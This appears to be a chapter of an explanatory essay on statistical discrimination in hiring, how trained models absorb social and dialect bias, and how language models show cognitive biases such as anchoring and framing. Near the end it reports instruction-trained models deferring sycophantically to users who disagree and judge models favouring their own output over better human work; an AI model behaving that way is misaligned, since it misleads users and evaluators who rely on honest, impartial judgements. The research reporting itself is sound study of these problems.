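Suppose 100 managers each hire one worker from an unfamiliar group in which 70% of workers do well. For 30 managers, the first hire does badly, and they never hire from the group again. The other 70 keep hiring and learn the true rate. If the 30 keep believing that nobody in the group does well, the managers' average estimate of the success rate is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 0%, or 49%. That is 21 percentage points too low, even though every manager remembers their own experience correctly.

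Denrell adds that the error fades when people have to meet anyway, as neighbours and colleagues do. People therefore end up with worse impressions of groups they rarely meet, even if they started with no preference.

Benson and Lepage (2025) found this pattern in real hiring. Managers whose early experiences with Black workers were bad went on to hire substantially fewer of them. Good and bad luck both affected whom managers hired next, but the effects of early bad experiences were particularly persistent. *Experience-Based Discrimination* (Lepage, 2024) models this asymmetry and describes prejudice as statistical discrimination based on incorrect group averages. Lepage reports that results from an experimental labour market support the model's main predictions.

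*Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (Edelman, Luca and Svirsky, 2017) found that Airbnb hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African-American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. The difference was greatest among hosts who had never had a Black guest. Lack of contact may have preserved these hosts' false beliefs, but hosts who dislike Black people would also have had no Black guests, so the cause is unclear.

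A good experience with one group can lead to a false belief that other groups are less helpful. Bai et al. (2022) simulated a player who chose 40 times among four groups, all of whose members helped 90% of the time. The player initially expected each group to help half the time. One success with a group raised that expectation to 67% and a second raised it to 75%, while the untried groups stayed at 50%. The player therefore kept returning to the same group and never found out that the others were just as helpful. When the simulated player chose groups at random instead, its estimates were more accurate. Bai et al. then ran two online experiments with a total of 2,404 people, who earned a cent each time someone helped them. These participants also formed false beliefs about differences between the groups.

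Arrow showed that a false belief can also become true. In his model, unlike Phelps's, the groups start out identical. If employers expect few members of group B to have skills, they offer them less reward for acquiring any, so fewer of them train and the employers turn out to be right. Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz showed in 1983 that careless reading can have a similar effect. In their model, as Fang and Moro set it out, how much a worker trains is proportional to *w*, because a worker gains little from a skill that employers fail to notice. A group whose résumés get a *w* of 0.3 would train three-eighths as much as one whose résumés get 0.8.

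### What filtering does not explain

In Phelps's formula, full information removes the gap, but some people discriminate even when they have full information. The economist Gary Becker published a theory in 1957 in which employers have a taste for discrimination. Quartz's *What is statistical discrimination* gives the example of a white manager who dislikes Black people and hires a weaker white applicant instead. His dislike works like a penalty that he subtracts from his estimate of the Black applicant. Even if he reads with perfect care and gives both résumés that look like a 70 a score of 70, a five-point penalty puts the applicant he dislikes at 65.

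The Czech landlords may have had both motives. Among those who opened the applicant's page, 84% invited majority applicants and 66% invited minority applicants. Dislike needn't explain all of the remaining 18-point gap, since few pages answer every doubt a landlord might have. But Bartoš and colleagues also cite a poll in which 86% of Czechs said they would be uncomfortable with Roma neighbours or find them unacceptable, and 61% said the same of Vietnamese neighbours. Learning whether a stranger smokes or has a steady job is unlikely to change such feelings.

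People may also believe what suits them. In 1971 Henri Tajfel and colleagues reported that people favoured members of their own group even when the researchers had divided them arbitrarily. The participants had no history with either group, so they had no evidence to misread or forget. Bai et al. mention several theories about motives, such as that people want to belong to a group they can be proud of, or to justify an existing hierarchy. Someone who believes that group B averages 50 because it excuses group B's low pay has a reason to explain away a résumé that looks like a 70. Reading more may not change this person's mind, so attempts to reduce prejudice need to do more than supply facts.

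Other disadvantages can arise without any belief about groups. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) defines discrimination to include treatment based on inadequately justified factors other than race, if that treatment disadvantages a racial group. Suppose a firm recruits by asking its employees to recommend friends. If 95 of its 100 employees are white and most people's friends are of their own race, few Black applicants will reach the recruiter. Even if she reads every résumé carefully and holds no beliefs about racial groups, the firm will stay almost entirely white.

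### Is it wrong to use an accurate average?

People disagree about whether the hurried employer wrongs the applicant from group B by giving her a 56 when the averages of 60 and 50 are correct.

The best defence is that 56 is the right estimate. Among applicants from group B whose résumés look like a 70 on a quick reading, true quality does average 56, because many of them are weaker than their résumés suggest. If the employer ignored the groups and used a common average of 55, she would give both applicants 59.5, which is 3.5 points too low for group A and 3.5 too high for group B. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that nobody can avoid generalising. A degree or a test score also predicts performance only on average, so relying on one means misjudging some individuals. Fang and Moro note that economists speak of "economic discrimination" only when employers pay people with the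 same expected productivity differently, which this employer doesn't do.

The best argument on the other side is that equally able applicants get different marks. Someone who deserves a 70 will get 63 on average if she belongs to group A and 56 if she belongs to group B. She has done nothing to earn the lower mark, she cannot leave the group, and she will face the same deduction from every employer who reasons this way. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson holds that treating people as individuals includes giving due weight to how they have shaped their own lives. This partly answers Schauer, because a degree, unlike ethnicity, is evidence of something the applicant chose to do.

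Researchers also disagree about whether the averages people use are accurate. SPSP's *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an essay from a society of social psychologists, objects to defining stereotypes as false, since it is logically impossible for every belief about groups to be wrong. The economist William Spriggs, quoted in Quartz, wrote that to Black economists statistical discrimination "is a model that makes no sense", and some researchers think the concept excuses racist attitudes. The essay's point is sound, but an employer relies on one particular belief, which may still be wrong. The managers who stopped hiring Black workers after early bad luck based their belief on experience, but they had also stopped collecting the evidence that could correct it.

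Relying on a group average is harder to excuse when the employer could easily have learned more. Ignoring the groups makes the hurried reader's estimate of each applicant 3.5 points less accurate, but the careful reader's only one point less accurate. An insurer who sells a policy to a new driver of 18 has little to go on except the record of other young drivers. An employer with an unopened résumé has a much weaker excuse, because the group average is her best evidence only until she reads it. Her excuse is weaker still if group B averages 50 because its members saw little point in training once employers stopped reading their résumés.

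## How do trained models acquire social bias?

If an employer replaced the hurried recruiter with a model, social bias could still enter at several points between collecting the training data and using the model's scores. The model would process every line of every résumé without getting tired or disliking anyone, but it would learn from records and text that people produced.

### Labels and targets

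A prediction algorithm learns to predict a recorded outcome, called its label. If the label is a manager's past decision, the model picks up the manager's bias. Amazon had this problem with a tool for vetting job applicants. New's *Worried About Bias in AI?* reports that the developers trained it on patterns in ten years of résumés, which suggested that men were more likely to get the job. The tool therefore marked down résumés that mentioned a women's college or women's groups. Amazon scrapped it in 2017 after trying to control the bias, and its recruiters had never relied on it alone. New calls this a success story because the company looked for the bias and acted on it, though the developers evidently could not remove the bias to the company's satisfaction.

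Training a model on facts instead of opinions does not always prevent bias. Suppose two salespeople each sell to 10% of the customers they visit. Their manager gives one of them a district with 1,000 customers and gives the other, who belongs to group B, a district with 600. The records correctly show 100 sales for the first and 60 for the second. But if managers often give group B smaller districts, a model trained to predict sales will underrate group B's skill. Sales are a poor proxy, or stand-in, for skill because they also depend on the size of the district. A health-care algorithm in the United States had the same fault because it used medical spending as a proxy for illness.

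### Deleting the group column

Developers might try to prevent bias by deleting the column that records each person's group from the training data. Suppose 200 equally able people applied for a job, and the managers, who ignored where applicants lived, hired 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

| Neighbourhood | Group | Applicants | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | A | 80 | 48 |
| North | B | 20 | 6 |
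| South | A | 20 | 12 |
| South | B | 80 | 24 |

Without the group column, the model can use only the neighbourhood. The managers hired 54 of the 100 northerners and 36 of the 100 southerners, so the model scores every northerner 0.54 and every southerner 0.36. If a similar set of people applies next year and the employer interviews the half with the highest scores, it will interview all the northerners and none of the southerners, which means 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap between the groups grows from 30 percentage points under the managers to 60 under the model.

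Neighbourhood predicts the managers' decisions only because it is a proxy for group. If the data had included the group column, the model could have learned that neighbourhood made no difference to the decisions. Real records contain many proxies, such as the women's colleges in Amazon's résumés, and a model can combine dozens of weak ones that no developer would think to remove.

The model's decisions then become new data. Suppose the employer again fills 90 posts, this time only with northerners, and retrains the model on both years' records. The records now show 144 hires among 200 northerners and 36 among 200 southerners, so the north's score rises to 0.72 and the south's falls to 0.18, though nobody's ability has changed. Using job performance as the label would not solve this, because the employer would have no new performance records for southerners. Managers who stop hiring from a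 group after one bad experience also get no new evidence of how its members perform.

### Too few examples

Training reduces the total error, which gives common cases more influence than rare ones. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 training photographs show people with lighter skin and 100 show people with darker skin, and a model gets 20 of those 100 wrong. Correcting all 20 would reduce the total error less than lowering the error rate on the other 9,900 by one percentage point, which would correct 99. A model must fit all its data with a limited number of weights, so the two changes can conflict, and when they do, training favours the larger group.

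*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Nobody had dealt with this, perhaps partly because the standard test sets were unbalanced. In one of them, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so a system could fail on most of them and still get a good overall score.

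Later tests of face recognition, a related task in which software judges whether two photographs show the same person, found that accuracy had improved greatly but the gaps had not closed. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), summarises tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In results from March 2025, the ten best systems wrongly matched photographs of different West Africans about 23 times as often, on average, as photographs of different Eastern Europeans. The chief scientist of one leading company told FAS that the racial difference in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. The larger figure does not measure the effect of race alone, because photographs from different countries may differ in lighting or camera, and mislabelled ones may be more common in some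 countries.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names under-representation in training data as one possible cause of false matches. The best evidence for this is a 2011 study, cited by FAS, in which Western systems did better on Caucasian faces and East Asian systems on East Asian faces. Microsoft also greatly improved its results for darker-skinned women after it balanced its data. But FAS cites other experiments in which balanced data did not produce equal accuracy, so a shortage of examples is probably not the whole explanation.

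### Associations in text

A language model can acquire social bias from ordinary text, without any hiring records. An early demonstration used word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in a space of about 300 dimensions and place words close together if they appear in similar contexts. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) examined embeddings that other researchers had trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. *Science* published a version of the paper in 2017.

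They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair ideas. People are faster at pairing flowers with pleasant words than insects with pleasant words, for example. For the embeddings, closeness replaced speed. A word's score was its average similarity to a list of pleasant words minus its average similarity to a list of unpleasant ones, and

effect size = (average score of flowers − average score of insects) / standard deviation of all the scores

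If flowers averaged 0.10 and insects −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the effect size would be 1.5. The largest possible value is 2.

| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant, African American names with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Men with career, women with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
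| Men with science, women with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The table shows that the embeddings' associations run in the same direction as people's. It doesn't show that the embeddings were more biased, because one column reflects variation among people and the other reflects variation among words. The embeddings also contained accurate information. For 50 occupations, the strength of the name's association with women had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in that job in the United States. The training procedure records whatever regularities the text contains and can't distinguish facts, such as those about nurses, from prejudices, such as those about names.

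### What instruction training changes

Raters who compare a language model's answers mark down openly racist ones, so instruction training makes such answers less likely. This training may do little about bias the raters never see.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, compared how 12 language models responded to tweets in African American English and to translations of them into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". Without mentioning race, they put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability each model gave to various adjectives as the next word. The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs.

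In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the words were in African American English and 62.1% when they were in standard English. Some of the words came from tweets that differed in content as well as dialect, so dialect may not explain the whole difference. The experiment shows the direction of the bias, although no court would decide a case this way.

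Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of training on human preferences by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without preference data, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with it. They rated the adjectives each model produced from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When they asked about African Americans directly, the average rating was 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5. For adjectives the models associated with African American English, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference small enough to be chance. The two models may have differed in other ways, but the results fit the explanation that preference data rarely include examples that teach a model to treat dialects equally.

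Hofmann and colleagues also conclude that the models' stereotypes about speakers of African American English are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in experiments. The comparison is uneven because the human figures come from surveys in which people chose adjectives for a named group, while the models reacted to a way of speaking. People react badly to the dialect too. In one experiment cited in the same paper, listeners judged a Black man giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when he spoke it.

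Researchers have since found dialect bias in newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, rate such pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The models rated the African American English versions worse, and the gap generally grew when they rated both versions together, as they might when ranking applicants. Naming the dialect widened the gap further. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found that models answered explicit questions favourably, but those questions named a racial group rather than a dialect. Training may have taught models to describe African Americans favourably without removing their bias against African American English.

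Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models with public weights, asking about prospective tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than standard American English, and Pidgin generally did worst. But the models preferred standard Nigerian English to standard American English when judging tenants, so the prestige of a dialect must matter, not only prejudice about nationality or race. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, however, and only two native speakers checked them. Neither study included the most capable models of late 2026.

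A shortage of African American English in training data may worsen models' bias against the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because filters meant to remove offensive text disproportionately remove it. Filtering text to reduce other social biases can therefore increase dialect bias.

### Models that reject stereotypes and still use them

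Indirect tests also find bias in models that reject stereotypes when asked about them. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024 preprint; published 2025), GPT-4 first took a standard test in which the text doesn't answer a question about two people, and it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. An indirect test then had eight models write one of two names or groups beside each word in a list.

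If a model gives Julia six home words and one office word, and gives Ben six office words and one home word, its bias score is 6/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.71. An even split scores 0, and a perfect stereotype scores 1. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight positive words and "black" beside all eight negative ones. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. When asked to invent a Black and a white applicant and recommend one as an executive and the other as a secretary, GPT-4 made the Black applicant the secretary more often than the white one. The models showed less bias in such decisions than in the word lists, and they refused about a fifth of the requests.

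Forcing a choice can make a small bias look large. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) asked six models built to choose between fixed options whether a girl or a boy had written phrases that gave no clue. One model gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59 but picked "girl" in 89% of the cases where it chose either sex. When "can't tell" was an option, that model and three others chose it every time. Bai and colleagues' word lists had no such option, so a near-perfect score for stereotyping may come from a slight preference that the model repeats for every word. The bias still matters if an employer's software forces the same kind of choice.

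A model can repeat stereotypes about women and still favour them when it makes a decision. In Havinga's test of 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, five of the six models gave women a higher chance of a favourable answer than men, by at most 1.5 percentage points. One of those five was also given ambiguous questions, and when it named a person, it chose the one who fitted a gender stereotype 81% of the time.

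### How similar is the human case?

People may acquire some of their prejudice in the same way. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues propose that researchers check whether exposure to language is enough to explain a prejudice before looking for other causes. People also suffer from a shortage of examples. They recognise faces of their own race more accurately than others, and FAS mentions the suggestion that this is because they see more faces of their own race. But a recruiter who has never heard of an applicant's school can look it up, while a model with fixed weights will score the applicant anyway unless its developers have given it a way to abstain or find out more.

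Gabbrielle Johnson argues that a program and a person can have biases with the same structure, meaning the same pattern of getting from facts about people to conclusions about them. In her example, two people and a program reject Mary for graduate study in mathematics. The program can produce that pattern without containing any statement about women, and the evaluator who claims to believe in equality might reason in the same way. This would explain why changing someone's stated beliefs can fail for the same reason as deleting the group column from a dataset. The person or program can still reach the old conclusions through proxies.

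One objection is that the same bias can have different causes, and the cause affects whether evidence will correct it. Suppose a model and a manager both rate group B five points too low. Retraining the model on enough accurate records should close the gap. The same records might correct a manager who had met only a few unrepresentative members of group B, but perhaps not one who dislikes the group. This doesn't refute Johnson's claim, because she says only that the two kinds of bias *can* share a structure. Her claim fits the manager who learned from a skewed sample much better than the one who has a motive to think badly of group B.

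## Do language models take cognitive shortcuts too?

When researchers give language models the experiments that revealed human shortcuts, irrelevant details often change the models' answers. A recruiter takes shortcuts because she is short of time, attention and memory, but models make errors in these experiments even though they can have a whole résumé in view at once and answer in seconds. Compared with people's errors, some of the models' are smaller, some are larger, and some go in the opposite direction.

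### How to test a model

Most of the experiments are paired tests, like those with names on résumés, but here the researcher adds or changes an irrelevant detail in a question. To test for anchoring, for example, a researcher can ask a model to choose a budget from 11 numbered options, then ask again with an unrelated number before the question. To allow for noise, the researcher repeats each version several times and compares the averages. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, uses this formula:

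score = direction × (average option with the detail − average option without it) / (number of options − 1)

The direction is +1 or −1, set so that the score is positive when the model's answer shifts the same way people's answers do. If a high number raises the average choice from option 5 to option 6.6, the score is 1.6/10, or 0.16. If it lowers the average choice to 3.4, the score is −0.16. A model with the negative score doesn't have the human bias, but the irrelevant number has still changed its answer by the same amount.

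Other tests have an answer that logic or arithmetic settles. One checks for the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, Linda is outspoken, bright and politically active, and most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

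Another test checks for base-rate neglect, or ignoring how common something is. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a medical test detects 90% of cases but gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 who are ill test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 who are healthy. The probability that someone with a positive result is ill is therefore 9/108, or about 8%, but someone who neglects the base rate might say 90%.

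### Older models

Early language models shared some human errors but not others. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) found that OpenAI's GPT-3 made the usual human mistake in the Linda problem but accounted for base rates in a taxi problem that people commonly get wrong. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths) later found that models' estimates often broke the rules of probability in human-like ways.

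In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) tested models on medical advice. They wrote ten short clinical cases, each in a neutral version and a version meant to trigger a known bias, and had GPT-4 answer as 500 imaginary clinicians. According to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of its answers when the case gave survival rates, and in 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 in earlier research on physicians.

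The order of the facts also affected GPT-4's answers. When a case began with the patient coughing up blood, GPT-4 always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis. When it began with the patient's history of chronic lung disease, GPT-4 did so 26% of the time. Of the ten biases, base-rate neglect was the only one GPT-4 didn't show. It corrected for false positives in 94% of its answers to one version of the problem and 93% to the other, though clinicians find this kind of problem hard.

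The comparison with physicians is rough because the physicians answered a similar question in other studies. The 500 clinicians were one model playing different roles, and the roles made little difference, so the study is closer to questioning one respondent repeatedly than to surveying 500. The results don't extend to all models, since Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect on the surgery question, and in some other cases its answers shifted in the opposite direction from people's.

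GPT-4 did better on questions that had one correct answer. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* describes a test of six models on 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam, to which researchers had added misleading cues. GPT-4 stood out for its resilience to the cues.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a similar division when they put 16 questions to 12 models from GPT-4's generation and earlier, 100 times each. Ten questions concerned beliefs, such as how probable something is, and six concerned preferences, such as which gamble to take. Larger and newer models were more rational about beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the belief questions correctly, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. Larger and newer models were less rational and more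 human-like about preferences. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the preference questions, and the more advanced Claude 3 Opus gave them to four.

One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and can take another $500 for certain or a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, it has received $2,000 and must either lose $500 for certain or take a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first part and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues count an answer as rational only if it takes the certain amount both times. But gambling both times is just as consistent, so a model can fail to count as rational on this question without contradicting itself.

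Bini and colleagues also told the models to answer as rational investors who maximise expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by only 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 on questions about beliefs.

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025), a much larger survey, collected over 2.8 million answers from 45 models and found bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances. Giving more detail in the prompt reduced most of the eight biases tested, by up to 14.9%. But it made models up to 8.8% more prone to attribute people's behaviour to their character when circumstances might explain it.

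These rates are hard to interpret, because Knipper and colleagues judged each answer on its own instead of comparing it with the answer to a neutral version of the question. A model that chose at random between a biased and an unbiased option would score 50%. Some answers counted as biased are also defensible. In one example, a player chooses between a certain 100 coins and a gamble that pays 150 on average but could lose 50. Taking the 100 coins counts as biased, though the player may only be cautious.

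### Does longer reasoning help?

Many newer models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Psychologists often attribute human biases to quick intuition and expect deliberate thought to correct them, so longer reasoning might also reduce bias in models. Kraishan tested this in October 2026 with seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, by giving them 30 managerial decisions, five for each of six biases.

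| Bias | Average score | Reliable across the five questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Yes |
| Framing | −0.34 | Yes |
| Loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) | −0.59 | No |
| Confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) | −0.14 | No |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting because of past investment) | −0.07 | No |
| Availability | −0.04 | No |

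Anchoring was the only bias that shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's, and it did so in all seven models. Framing changed the models' answers more than anchoring did, but in the opposite direction to people's. The other scores may depend on which five questions Kraishan used. The negative score for loss aversion may not be a fault, since a model that always chose the option with the higher average payoff would also score negative.

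Reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases. The average shift, ignoring direction, was 0.03 higher in reasoning models than in comparable models without reasoning, a difference small enough to be chance. No model's bias reliably fell as its reasoning grew longer. Much longer reasoning might still help, since the models reasoned only briefly. Kraishan allowed them up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 600.

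Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered anchoring on all five questions, but the result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Even if the reduction is real, it averaged only 0.015, about a tenth of the original effect.

Writing out the steps helps much more when a question has an answer that the model can calculate. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested four models on problems about combining two groups' success rates. Suppose 60% of people belong to a group that succeeds 50% of the time, and 40% belong to a group that succeeds 40% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 46%, whether the prompt gives the groups' success rates or their failure rates of 50% and 60%. The models' estimates for the two versions differed by 9.2 percentage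 points on average when they answered directly, but the gap disappeared when they wrote out the arithmetic first. Reasoning made no clear difference on Kraishan's questions, perhaps because they call for judgement rather than calculation.

The steps also have to suit the problem. In an earlier experiment with similar questions and unusual answer scales, such as 0 to 13, Jhang gave GPT-4o-mini a template for updating a belief with new evidence, and the framing gap grew from 13 points to 33.

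### The newest models

Jhang's main experiments, published in November 2026, included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On problems like the disease example, with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, the models' answers were so close to the correct probabilities that a better way of asking could barely improve them, so Jhang dropped the planned statistical tests. Even Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did well when the prompt set out the numbers clearly.

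Anchoring had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang showed models a supposedly random number, either 1.5 times the true value of some quantity or the true value divided by 1.5, then asked them to estimate the quantity. Jhang's index is 0 if both numbers led to the same estimate and 1 if the estimates were as far apart as the numbers. The two large models scored low, while Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, so its estimates nearly matched whichever number it saw.

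A model that has already learned the fact can easily pass this test. GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the true answer so often in trials that Jhang withdrew the formal anchoring tests for them. A low score therefore doesn't show how such a model would estimate something it hasn't learned, such as a fair salary for a particular applicant.

Jhang also tested hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable after learning that it happened. Jhang told the models how a situation had turned out, then asked them to set the outcome aside and judge how likely it had been. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome a slightly *lower* probability when they had been told about it than when they hadn't. Kraishan suggests that training may have overcorrected some human biases, which could explain both this result and the reversed framing effect.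 Neither study tested this explanation directly.

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with people by giving it a task about political events that people had already done, along with profiles that matched the human participants. GPT-5's estimates for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 100%. It sometimes made conjunction errors, rating two events together as more probable than the less likely one, but unlike some people, it never rated them together as more probable than the more likely one. Jhang reports overall conjunction error rates in the study of 18.8% for GPT-5 and 58.5% for people.

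GPT-5 was therefore more consistent than people, though not necessarily more accurate.

### Famous puzzles and unfamiliar ones

The Linda problem appears in many books and articles, usually with the correct answer, so a model can get it right without being able to apply the conjunction rule elsewhere. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from Jev, a model TypeSafe AI built to return quick choices and probabilities instead of text. Jev answered a classic conjunction question correctly all 500 times it was asked. With the details changed, it was wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 conjunction questions, it broke the rule in 54% of 15,000 responses.

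General language models can also do well on a famous rule and badly on a less famous one. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6. They committed the conjunction fallacy in 0% to 10% of cases, but failed 28% to 33% of the checks on whether an estimate kept moving in the same direction as a "dose" increased.

A model's choices can also stay almost the same while its probabilities change. Imperatrice and colleagues tested Jev on Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Among people, describing the options by deaths instead of lives saved had cut the share who chose the certain option by 50 percentage points. For Jev, that share fell only from 100% to 97%, but the probability it gave to the gamble rose by 34 points. In a new version of the problem, the same change of wording lowered that probability by 11 points. Such changes would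 hardly affect software that used only Jev's choices, but software that acted on its probabilities might behave quite differently.

Jev showed less anchoring than people did. In a 2006 experiment, legal professionals recommended an average sentence of 5.28 months for a shoplifter after rolling a total of 3 on two dice, and 7.81 months after rolling a 9. When Imperatrice and colleagues put the same totals in Jev's prompt, its average sentences were 6.25 and 6.55 months. The human difference was about eight times as large, although Jev's answers had to lie between three and nine months, which limited how much they could differ.

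### Why would a model with ample memory do this?

A model trained on human text may learn to imitate human errors. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, copied behaviour described in a prompt. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show which currency people like, since 12 is more than 11, but the models became more likely to accept a safe payment if it was in Tenits. In another experiment, the researchers described how people had responded to a series of bets. The models copied the reported attitude to losses about as strongly when it came from 43 people as when it came from 10,583.

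The models even copied behaviour that was described as a bias in the prompt. Researchers measure loss aversion with a number that is 1 if someone gives equal weight to losses and gains, and 2 if losses count double. GPT-4o scored 1.09 without reading an abstract, 1.79 after reading one from a paper that reported an average of 1.96 in people, and 1.04 after reading one that reported 1.07. This result is less convincing because the models were instructed to answer using only the information provided, which comes close to asking them to copy it.

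An experiment by Bini and colleagues provides better evidence for imitation. They gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human choices and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. The share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but a detailed procedure for calculating expected utility caused no such drop, so the description of human errors probably mattered more than the length of the prompt. Still, imitation can't explain why Kraishan's models reversed the framing effect, since accurate imitation would have reproduced it.

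Training on human feedback could also make a model's choices more like people's, because raters may favour answers that match their own attitudes to risk. Bini and colleagues conjecture that this partly explains the trend they found on questions of preference. Kraishan cites earlier research which found that ChatGPT no longer made some of the intuitive errors of earlier GPT models, but also that instruction training introduced biases the original models lacked. Comparing one generation of models with the next can't isolate the effect of feedback, since developers usually change the data and the size of the model at the same time.

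A model may also fail to use all of a long text well, even when the text fits in its input. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o whole scientific papers but gave Qwen2.5 only the abstracts, partly because Qwen2.5's performance tends to get worse with long inputs. This weakness could matter when a model reads a long personnel file, but it can't explain most of the results here, because the questions were only a few sentences or paragraphs long.

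Jhang's arithmetic problems suggest a closer parallel with people. The students who had five seconds to multiply eight numbers had to guess from an unfinished calculation. A model that must reply at once with a single number is in a similar position, because it can do only a fixed amount of computation before it produces each token. Writing out the steps solves that problem, but more memory doesn't. Anchoring may need a different explanation. In ordinary text, a number that comes just before a question is usually relevant to the answer, so a model that has learned to use such numbers may also use one that came from a pair of dice.

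### Order, deference and self-preference

Some distortions depend less on a question's content than on how a person uses the model, such as the order in which they list the options. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev to choose between a programme that eliminated one risk and an equally costly programme that prevented more harm overall. Jev chose the one that prevented more harm in 99.6% of responses when it was listed second, but in only 65.6% when it was listed first. People are prone to order effects too, but an employer who lets software act on thousands of answers may never see the options in a different order.

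Instruction-trained models also tend to defer to users by changing their answers when a user disagrees, a habit known as sycophancy. They might pick up a user's cognitive biases in the same way. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested this on eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Some questions came after a message from a user whose reasoning showed a particular bias, some came after a neutral message, and the rest had no message before them.

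The biased message increased the models' bias in six of the eight, by 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale where the models started between 0.34 and 0.44. But in five of those six, the neutral message increased it by more. A user's bias also didn't mainly strengthen the same bias in the model. Most of the increase seems to have come from having a conversation at all, so the biases that researchers measure with an isolated question may differ from those that appear in ordinary use.

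Models can also favour their own work when they act as judges, as documented in a 2024 benchmark that Imperatrice and colleagues cite. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that recent models preferred their own output to better human work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Employers should therefore give little weight to a model's opinion on whether its assessment of an applicant is better than a recruiter's.

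## Do prediction algorithms treat groups more fairly than the people whose decisions they replace?

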